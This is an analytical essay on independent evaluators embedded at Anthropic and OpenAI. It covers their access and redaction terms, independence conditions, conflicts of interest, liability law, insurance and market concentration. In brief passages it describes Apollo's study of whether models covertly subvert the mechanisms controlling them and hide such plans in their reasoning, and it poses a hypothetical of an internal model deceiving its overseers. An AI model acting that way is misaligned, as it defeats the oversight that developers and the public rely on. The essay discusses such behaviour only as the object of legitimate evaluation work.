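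METR used its deeper access to study how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

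Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

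METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic, but the disagreement was fairly mild and doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that called for it to stop using a model.

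Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations. The employee-like access it announced in October was for METR. Using several evaluators makes it more likely that one will notice what another misses, but Anthropic chooses all of them.

Aswad asked in the online journal Just Security whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. The answer from METR's November reports is mixed. An outsider can now contradict Anthropic in public after seeing its internal evidence, but Anthropic decides how much of that evidence everyone else sees.

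### What OpenAI offered its four evaluators

OpenAI has offered independent evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Altman pledged on 12 September to give them "employee-like access". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering, under the agreements it announced on 16 November, "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

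| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of the run's model versions, outputs and monitoring records |
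| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |

Mowshowitz considers these four to be good choices and welcomes OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but he argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge, and he reads that omission as a retreat from a much stronger commitment.

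METR can choose which problems to look for in the training run and design its own experiments. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring systems again. But the first assessment covers a single run, so METR can't say much about how OpenAI trains models in general.

Goodfire's work is harder to describe as assurance. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve OpenAI's models, but it mostly serves OpenAI and only secondarily provides a check that outsiders can rely on.

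Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

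Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may disclose whether this affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its overseers in a test, Transluce couldn't tell the public until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

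Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This is a real safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule executives, and it closely resembles how a company's auditors can report to its audit committee.

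### What Apollo can publish

Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it if the model planned it. Apollo will publish one report on the first question and another on the remaining three.

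OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. Apollo calls this openness about its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

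The terms that Mowshowitz quotes are stricter about conversations with OpenAI's employees. Under those terms, Apollo can publish information based on these conversations only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The agreement calls OpenAI's confirmation an attestation, but accountants use that word for an independent party's conclusion.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for three days during training. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the failure. If it doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to its monitoring, and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it can't report the failure on the engineer's word.

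There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Engineers can misremember or speculate about work they didn't do, and auditors look for other evidence before relying on what a client's staff tell them. A formal confirmation would also make it harder for OpenAI to change its account later. But the fewer records Apollo can inspect, the more often it will need OpenAI's permission to use what it has learned.

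Apollo itself thinks the access is too narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, develops the idea and proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. The pilot follows that design, but Apollo also warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

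By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

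Apollo could have refused the pilot. By accepting, it got evidence that no outsider had seen before and a chance of better terms later, but it also let OpenAI announce that a respected evaluator was working inside the company. Apollo's public criticism makes people less likely to mistake the pilot for a full examination. The final reports will need to be equally blunt about what Apollo couldn't examine.

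### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, a group of researchers and evaluators published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) opened with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators under at least five conditions:

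1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. They should have full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No developer should own or govern them, they should have no "other significant commercial business" with developers, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company.
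3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly to the company's board and publish their evidence. Developers should be able to redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
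5. Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments. They should also be able to talk candidly to staff one to one.

Accenture fails the first condition. The signatories don't object to a developer paying for the evaluation itself, but they do object to "other" business between the two companies, such as Accenture's Claude practice. This business is hard to call insignificant, especially for Anthropic, because it includes a dedicated business group and the largest deployment of Claude Code. Accenture could still argue that it isn't "significant" for a company of its size, since the 30,000 people due for training are less than 4 per cent of its workforce.

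The Forum has an interest in this condition too. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and the Forum's members could compete with Accenture for evaluation work. A ban on other commercial business would exclude many consultancies and leave more of the field to the specialists. The condition therefore needs careful examination, but it still seems right, because an evaluator that profits when a developer's product sells well has a reason to go easy on it.

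METR comes closer to meeting the conditions at Anthropic. Its access is close to that of the company's risk-assessment team, which is almost exactly what the fifth condition requires. But the arrangement falls short on the third condition because Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories that condition permits. Anthropic said it was protecting secrets useful to competitors, so the redactions it made may have fallen within those categories, but the terms did not limit it to them.

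At OpenAI, the specialists do well on some conditions and badly on others. OpenAI chose several organisations with different skills, and Transluce can contact a board committee directly. But Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like", and Apollo doesn't consider its own terms adequate. The ban on publishing Transluce's findings about internal-only models conflicts with the third condition, because it covers a whole class of results and has no published time limit. The rule about Apollo's conversations with employees conflicts with it too, because OpenAI can withhold confirmation without having to show that secrecy protects anyone.

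None of the arrangements gives an evaluator much protection against losing future work. Anthropic can stop paying Accenture. Transluce receives no fee, but it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 and hasn't yet settled the details with OpenAI. OpenAI could respond to a critical report by offering terms Transluce couldn't accept, without openly punishing it.

The signatories cite a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to turn such conditions into rules. The Forum published it in December 2025, with a checklist that evaluators can attach to their reports. Transluce has used it for an evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems, METR has used it for a report on frontier risks, and SecureBio has included it in its principles. AEF-1 bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but it handles many smaller conflicts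 through disclosure, which helps readers decide how far to trust a report but doesn't remove the conflict.

### Are the nonprofits too close to the industry?

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between many of the Forum's twelve members and AI companies. Billionaires who invest in those companies also fund charities that help create evaluation groups. Much of the money comes from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

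Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI research. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also signed the Forum's letter as a co-founder of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. His roles connect the nonprofit evaluators to the commercial certification business.

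Bak-Coleman borrows his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details. He asks readers to imagine that the developers were oil companies and the evaluators got their money from charities funded by oil investors. He expects defenders to reply that donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to judge the structure without knowing anyone's private motives.

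His argument is persuasive about appearances but is weaker evidence that the findings are wrong. It also isn't obvious which way any bias would likely run. A donor who owns shares in AI companies gains when the industry prospers, but many donors in this network give money because they fear what AI could do, and an evaluator who depends on them might be tempted to exaggerate a danger. METR has disagreed with Anthropic, and Apollo has complained about OpenAI, which also counts against the idea that these groups simply protect developers. These disputes don't settle the question, because outsiders wouldn't see a finding that an evaluator had quietly softened.

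People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. He read its roughly nineteen pages and wrote a second article about its gaps. He notes that medical journals have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades, and that their international editors' committee has a policy that fits on about a page. AEF-1 hardly draws on that experience. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and around a third are self-citations.

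The most serious gap he identifies concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

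Bak-Coleman found examples of evaluators with ties to the developers they assessed. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI listed them as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

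Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a rival developer from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the developer under evaluation from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but not to stop the work. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI might reasonably worry about a competitor's investment in a company that studies the inside of OpenAI's models, and readers might wonder whether Goodfire would be equally frank about both developers.

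The cardiologists' associations that write American treatment guidelines have a stricter rule, which Bak-Coleman cites for comparison. An expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that those ties affect. An evaluation team could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company's systems work while others decide what the evidence shows. The team would keep that employee's expertise, which matters because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer.

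Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for being too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, and for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better disclosure rules could fix much of this. His point about future access is harder to fix, because even an evaluator with no shares, job offer or fee knows that its next chance to examine a model depends on the developer it is about to criticise.

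## Who is liable when an evaluation is wrong?

An evaluator that reports a serious flaw in a client's model may lose the client. If it hides the flaw and someone discovers it later, it may face lawsuits and lose other customers. The law could make hiding a flaw very expensive, but it probably adds little to the cost now, because few people apart from the developer could win damages from an evaluator whose report was wrong.

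### What an evaluator gains by reporting bad news

On financial grounds alone, an evaluator gains by reporting a flaw when

d(L + R) > q(F + C)

The left side is what the evaluator can expect to lose by hiding the flaw, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by reporting it:

- d is the chance that the flaw comes to light and someone traces the failure to the evaluator
- L is what the evaluator would then pay in damages and legal costs
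- R is the other business it would lose
- q is the chance that the client drops the evaluator after a bad report
- F is the evaluation fees it hopes to earn from that client in future
- C is its income from advisory work connected with the client, such as installing the client's models for other companies

Suppose a firm expects $10 million in future evaluation fees from a developer and $90 million from advisory work, and sees a 30 per cent chance of losing all of it if it reports a flaw. Reporting the flaw then costs the firm $30 million on average. If a cover-up has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, L + R must exceed $300 million before the firm gains by being honest. Without the advisory work, reporting the flaw would cost $3 million on average, and L + R would only have to exceed $30 million.

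These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out conscience, which probably matters a lot to people who became evaluators because they were worried about AI. But the formula does show how much depends on d, which falls when a developer can remove evidence from reports, because outsiders are then less likely to notice what an evaluator hid. If d fell to 2 per cent, L + R would have to exceed $1.5 billion for the firm with advisory work and $150 million for the firm without it.

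### Why a large firm has more to lose

In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) argued that an auditor with many clients has a stronger reason to be honest with each of them. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. The first audit of a client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Firms competing for the client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them and expect to make the money back from later fees. This gives the client power over its auditor, who loses those later profits if the client leaves.

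But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and they may leave if they learn that it cheated for one of them. DeAngelo treated these profits as a "collateral bond", a kind of deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm has more clients, so it has more to lose.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators of frontier models, who also need time to learn a developer's systems. Suppose an evaluator has several clients worth $10 million each, does no advisory work and faces no damages. With the same invented odds as before, it gains by being honest only if dishonesty could lose it more than $30 million of other business, which would require at least four other clients to leave. A specialist with two clients has only $10 million of other business to lose, so it would not gain by being honest.

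Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced by the argument, which they called "mechanistic", and noted that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also found it unclear why a larger deposit would make an auditor more likely to discover a problem. That objection is especially relevant to AI, where a firm could have every reason to report deception in a model but not know how to detect it.

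Large firms also tend to sell more kinds of service, so they may have a larger C as well as a larger R. Accenture has far more other business to lose than Apollo Research, but it also has a consulting practice built around the models it evaluates. Its R is also much smaller than its total revenue. A retailer that hires Accenture to run its payroll software probably wouldn't leave because Faculty had missed signs of deception in a Claude model. The customers most likely to leave are those who buy Accenture's judgement about AI, and they may account for a small part of its sales.

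The people who write the report may also have different interests from the firm as a whole. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) compared audit clients by their sales, which roughly track audit fees. The largest client of each of the then Big Five firms made up less than 0.2 per cent of the firm's total client sales. Within a local office, however, the average client made up about 8 per cent, so losing a big one could mean job cuts and lower pay for the partners there. Faculty is in a similar position inside Accenture.

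Reynolds and Francis nevertheless found that auditors were tougher on their offices' larger clients. Among 2,439 companies in apparent financial trouble, those that mattered most to the local office were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Investors can and do sue auditors of listed companies, but AI evaluators have less to fear from the courts, so the same pressure may not make them as tough on large clients.

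### What the developer can claim

The developer has the clearest right to sue, because it has a contract with the evaluator. If a developer pays an evaluator to ask its model 400 virology questions, and the evaluator asks only 200 but reports a full test, the developer can claim for the resulting losses. But a developer seldom complains about a report that is too favourable, at least until something goes wrong. By then it may have trouble arguing that the evaluator misled it, especially if its own staff knew about the flaw.

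A liability cap in the contract can also limit what the developer can recover, often to the fees for the work or a multiple of them. If Brackley's contract capped damages at $10 million, the firm in the first example would gain by being honest only if it also stood to lose $290 million in other ways. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. If Brackley promised to pay any damages that outsiders won from the evaluator, the evaluator could take on risky work without going bankrupt, but its L would fall almost to zero and it would rely on the developer it was evaluating to pay its legal bills.

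Even without a cap, a developer or anyone else suing an evaluator would have to prove that it was careless. Carelessness is easier to prove in accounting, where a court can compare an auditor's work with detailed professional standards. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. An evaluator that missed a flaw could therefore argue that it had done as much as any other evaluator would have. Anthropic also said that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", but that statement gives nobody a right to sue the evaluator.

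### When outsiders can sue

Courts have long been reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors for carelessness. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered a case in which accountants auditing a rubber importer had missed a false entry of more than $700,000. They had supplied 32 numbered copies of their certificate, knowing that the importer would use them to raise money. Ultramares lent the importer money after seeing one, and the importer went bankrupt.

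Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but he held that the accountants had no duty to Ultramares to be careful. Otherwise, he reasoned, one slip could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left them liable for fraud, which included pretending to know something they didn't. This ruling would not protect an evaluator that described tests it had never run.

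English courts reached a similar position by considering the report's purpose. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo sued the auditors of Fidelity, an electrical firm it had bought shares in and then taken over, saying it had relied on accounts they had checked carelessly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an adviser is liable for this kind of loss only to a known recipient who relies on the advice for a specific purpose that the adviser knew about. Caparo's claim failed because it had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, while the law requires company audits so that shareholders can vote on how directors run the company.

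According to *Liability of auditors* (Huntley and Mirchandani, 1996), the High Court's decision in *ADT v. BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995) showed that *Caparo* doesn't always protect auditors from claims by outsiders. An evaluator that met a developer's biggest customer and personally vouched for a model would be taking a much greater risk than one that simply published its results.

The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) is the most relevant precedent for evaluators of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both based in San Francisco. Arthur Young audited Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable personal computer, and approved accounts for 1982 that showed a profit of $69,000. An expert witness for the investors who sued thought the company had lost more than $3 million, and listed over 40 faults in the audit. One of Arthur Young's own senior auditors had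 found $1.3 million of unrecorded debts and recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but his superiors didn't tell the board. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983.

A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The Supreme Court rejected the rule behind that award and held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can still sue over careless misstatements if they relied on them in a transaction that the auditor intended to influence, and over deliberate fraud if the auditor could reasonably have foreseen that it would affect them.

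Suppose an evaluator carelessly reports that Wren can't break into computer networks, knowing that Brackley will show the report to an insurer deciding whether to cover the model. If the insurer relies on the report and loses money, it has a good claim under both the English and the Californian rule. A hospital that found the report online and then bought Wren has a much weaker claim, because the evaluator didn't write the report to influence that purchase. If Wren breaks into another hospital whose managers have never heard of the report, they can't claim to have relied on it. An evaluator may therefore owe a duty of care to almost no one when it publishes its findings for the general public.

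Courts have applied similar reasoning to technical experts. Environmental Law Reporter (1993) summarises a case in which a property seller sued the consultant the buyer had hired to check for contamination. The seller lost because she couldn't show that the consultant owed her a duty. An evaluator of AI models is more like that consultant than like an accountant, so avoiding accountants' titles and methods probably wouldn't change its legal position much.

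Courts may treat physical injuries differently. In an American ruling reproduced in *Economic Harm*, a set of legal extracts on a Harvard University website, the court said it applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures an outsider, but stricter limits when the outsider only loses money. Someone poisoned with a model's help might therefore have a better case against the evaluator than an investor who lost money. But the victim would still have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty. They would also have to show that a correct report would have prevented the harm, because the developer could have released the model anyway.

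Architects have had less success than auditors in avoiding such claims. *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* concerned homes that were allegedly unsafe for significant parts of the year. A trial court dismissed the claim against the architects because they only made recommendations and didn't decide how to build the homes, but the California Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. An evaluator that only tests a finished model has much less influence over it than an architect has over a building. But one that works inside a developer for months and helps design safeguards would find it harder to claim that it was just an observer.

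### Could investors sue over a safety assessment?

People who buy shares in a developer may have a stronger claim. A company that sells shares to the American public files a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if that statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important. The law firm Bracewell describes this as effectively strict liability, subject to certain defences (*Section 11 in Review*, 2024). Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they relied on the false statement.

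The people investors can sue under *§ 77k* of the U.S. Code include experts such as accountants, engineers, appraisers and "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". An expert is liable only if the company named it with its consent, and only for its own part of the registration statement or for its own report used in connection with the statement. It can defend itself by proving that it investigated properly and had reasonable grounds to believe what it said.

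This could cover an AI evaluator. Suppose Brackley's registration statement says that an outside laboratory found that Wren could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and the laboratory agrees to let Brackley name it and cite its report. If the finding was false and important to investors, they could argue that the laboratory was an expert under section 11. The laboratory might reply that AI evaluation isn't yet a profession, since anyone can set up as an evaluator. That argument looks weak because section 11's wording is broad and its list includes engineers, but a court would have to decide.

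Evaluators can easily avoid this liability because the developer needs their consent to name them. A company can't normally sell shares to the public without audited accounts, so its auditor has to accept the liability if the sale is to go ahead. No such rule requires a safety assessment, so if the evaluator refuses consent, the developer can leave the assessment out.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a promise to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if other companies don't slow down. That promise describes Anthropic's own plans, so it wouldn't by itself make any evaluator liable as an expert. The filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors who have read this warning would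 find it harder to argue that anyone had told them the models were safe.

### How much an evaluator can lose

A court can award more in damages than an evaluator can pay. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a claim for 10 per cent of General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five accounting firm. In practice, a claimant can't collect more from an evaluator than its assets and insurance.

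Accounting networks limit the loss further, because their member firms are legally separate. Someone who won a lawsuit against EY's American firm over an AI assessment could normally collect only from that firm and its insurers. Its partners could lose what they had invested in it, but usually not their personal assets. Damage to the shared brand would be harder to contain, as Arthur Andersen's collapse showed. Accenture isn't a network, but a parent company isn't normally responsible for its subsidiaries' debts either. So it matters whether Accenture itself or a smaller subsidiary signs the contract.

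A nonprofit evaluator may have very little money to lose in a lawsuit. Suppose one has $3 million in the bank, most of it given by donors for particular projects. A $5 million judgment would close it just as a $200 million one would, and the victims would recover very little in either case. If it accepts no fees and does no advisory work, it also has less to lose by reporting a flaw, though it still risks being refused access to the next model. Even when the threat of damages can't keep it honest, concern for its reputation can, because its donors and readers may quickly abandon it if they catch it hiding something.

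### What insurance covers

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when someone claims that a firm did its work carelessly. Until recently, many policies didn't mention AI and so might have covered it by default. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide to the 2026 market by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers adding exclusions, narrowing definitions or refusing to cover AI work. Others have begun to cover specified AI risks, but such policies are still uncommon.

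The broadest insurance exclusion for AI would leave an AI evaluator with little useful cover. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which excludes claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Even an evaluator that used no AI itself could lose its cover, because a claim about a missed flaw would arise from the developer's model.

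Other new exclusions affect evaluators less directly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, rather than careless professional work. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from such policies, and regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

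Insurance weakens the deterrent against dishonest evaluation because an insured evaluator pays less of any damages itself, although a careless one may face higher premiums. But without insurance, a small evaluator could go bankrupt defending a single claim, and cautious clients might refuse to hire it. Large firms can also use captives, insurers they own, which Fenwick describes companies using to cover AI risks that ordinary insurers won't. A fifteen-person laboratory could hardly afford one, which gives it another reason to sell to a larger firm.

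### When the developer threatens the evaluator

Legal risk can also discourage an evaluator from reporting a flaw. A developer might sue for breach of confidentiality, or claim that a mistaken warning delayed a release and cost it sales. Even a nonprofit that earns nothing from the developer can face this risk. Suppose it sees a 5 per cent chance that a critical report will lead to a lawsuit costing it $4 million. Reporting the flaw would then cost it $200,000 on average. If a cover-up has a 10 per cent chance of coming out, L + R must exceed $2 million for hiding the flaw to cost more on average than reporting it.

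Outside researchers who test public models without the developer's help also face risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that they risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even though red-teaming requires them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to such researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing security weaknesses. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to close those researchers' accounts. The paper argues that developers shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith, because a developer could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose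 findings it disliked. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time.

These commitments would do less for embedded evaluators, who sign confidentiality agreements and see trade secrets every day. Almost any detailed criticism they publish could lead to a dispute over whether it reveals a trade secret. They need a contract that specifies what they can publish and bars the developer from suing over findings they report in good faith. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition against retaliation covers such lawsuits, but it protects an evaluator only if the developer agrees to it.

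## What changes if a few firms evaluate every developer?

If one or two firms evaluated every frontier developer, a mistake in their methods could leave the same flaw undetected at all the developers, and developers would struggle to replace an evaluator that turned out to be dishonest. Large evaluators could also put staff inside several developers at once and survive losing a client. Most of these effects are still predictions, but business ties have already narrowed the choice of large firms. Accenture has alliances with both Anthropic and OpenAI to deploy their models, and Deloitte has one with Anthropic.

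### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with half the market adds 2,500 points to the index, while a firm with a tenth adds 100.

Suppose six developers each award one evaluation contract, all of equal value. If six evaluators win one each, every evaluator has 16.67 per cent of the market and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,667. If one evaluator wins three contracts and three others win one each, the large one adds 2,500 points and the small ones about 278 each, for a total of about 3,333.

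The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* describes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. American authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or results in a firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The thresholds look fairly secure. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines because such rules "work best when there's some stability". According to Stan, Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the developers.

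If six evaluators had equal shares of the market, a merger between any two would meet both tests. The index rises by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so it would rise by about 556 points, to 2,222. The merged firm would have a third of the market.

But this test would probably miss a deal like Accenture's purchase of Faculty. If the buyer has no share of the evaluation market, the product in the formula is zero and the index doesn't change, even though the purchase can give an evaluator a parent that earns money from the models under test. The presumption also doesn't apply when a firm grows by winning more contracts, so the index could rise from 1,667 to 3,333 without a merger for the authorities to review.

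### Why the shares are hard to count

In practice, a developer can use several evaluators. Anthropic lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, while OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Together, the two developers have seven arrangements with six evaluators. If each arrangement counts equally, METR has two-sevenths of the market, the others have a seventh each, and the index is about 1,837, just above the American threshold.

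That figure gives Accenture's planned five-year programme the same weight as Transluce's six-week pilot. An index based on spending would be very different, because Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR and Transluce have worked for developers without a fee. If Accenture received 80 per cent of developers' spending on outside evaluation, the index would be at least 6,400.

If evaluators were ranked by how many developers they cover instead, METR would be near the top. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies that later signed the Accord. METR, a small nonprofit, had therefore examined most of the signatories before Accenture began its work at Anthropic. An evaluator can greatly influence what the public believes about frontier models while earning almost nothing from developers.

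The boundaries of the market are also unclear. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo in models that scheme, so a developer worried about either risk couldn't simply replace one evaluator with the other. When market shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice allows significant competitors to be counted instead, which seems more sensible here. The count should include only organisations able to investigate the particular risk.

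### Which large firms have ties to the developers?

Even if many large firms offer AI assurance, few may be free of other business with a given developer. The table shows the business ties that the six signatories of the White House Accord have with the Big Four and Accenture. An "alliance" is an arrangement to sell a developer's models or help customers deploy them. "Not established" means a tie may or may not exist.

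| Signatory | Accenture | Deloitte | EY, KPMG and PwC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alliance; not its financial auditor | Alliance; audit role not established | Not established |
| OpenAI | Alliance; not its financial auditor | Not established | Not established |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | Alliances not established; not their financial auditor | Not established | Not established |

Accenture doesn't audit company accounts, so it can't be any signatory's financial auditor. It agreed in its alliance with OpenAI to use ChatGPT Enterprise itself and become one of OpenAI's primary AI partners, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture's alliances with OpenAI and Anthropic both cover financial services, life sciences, health and the public sector.

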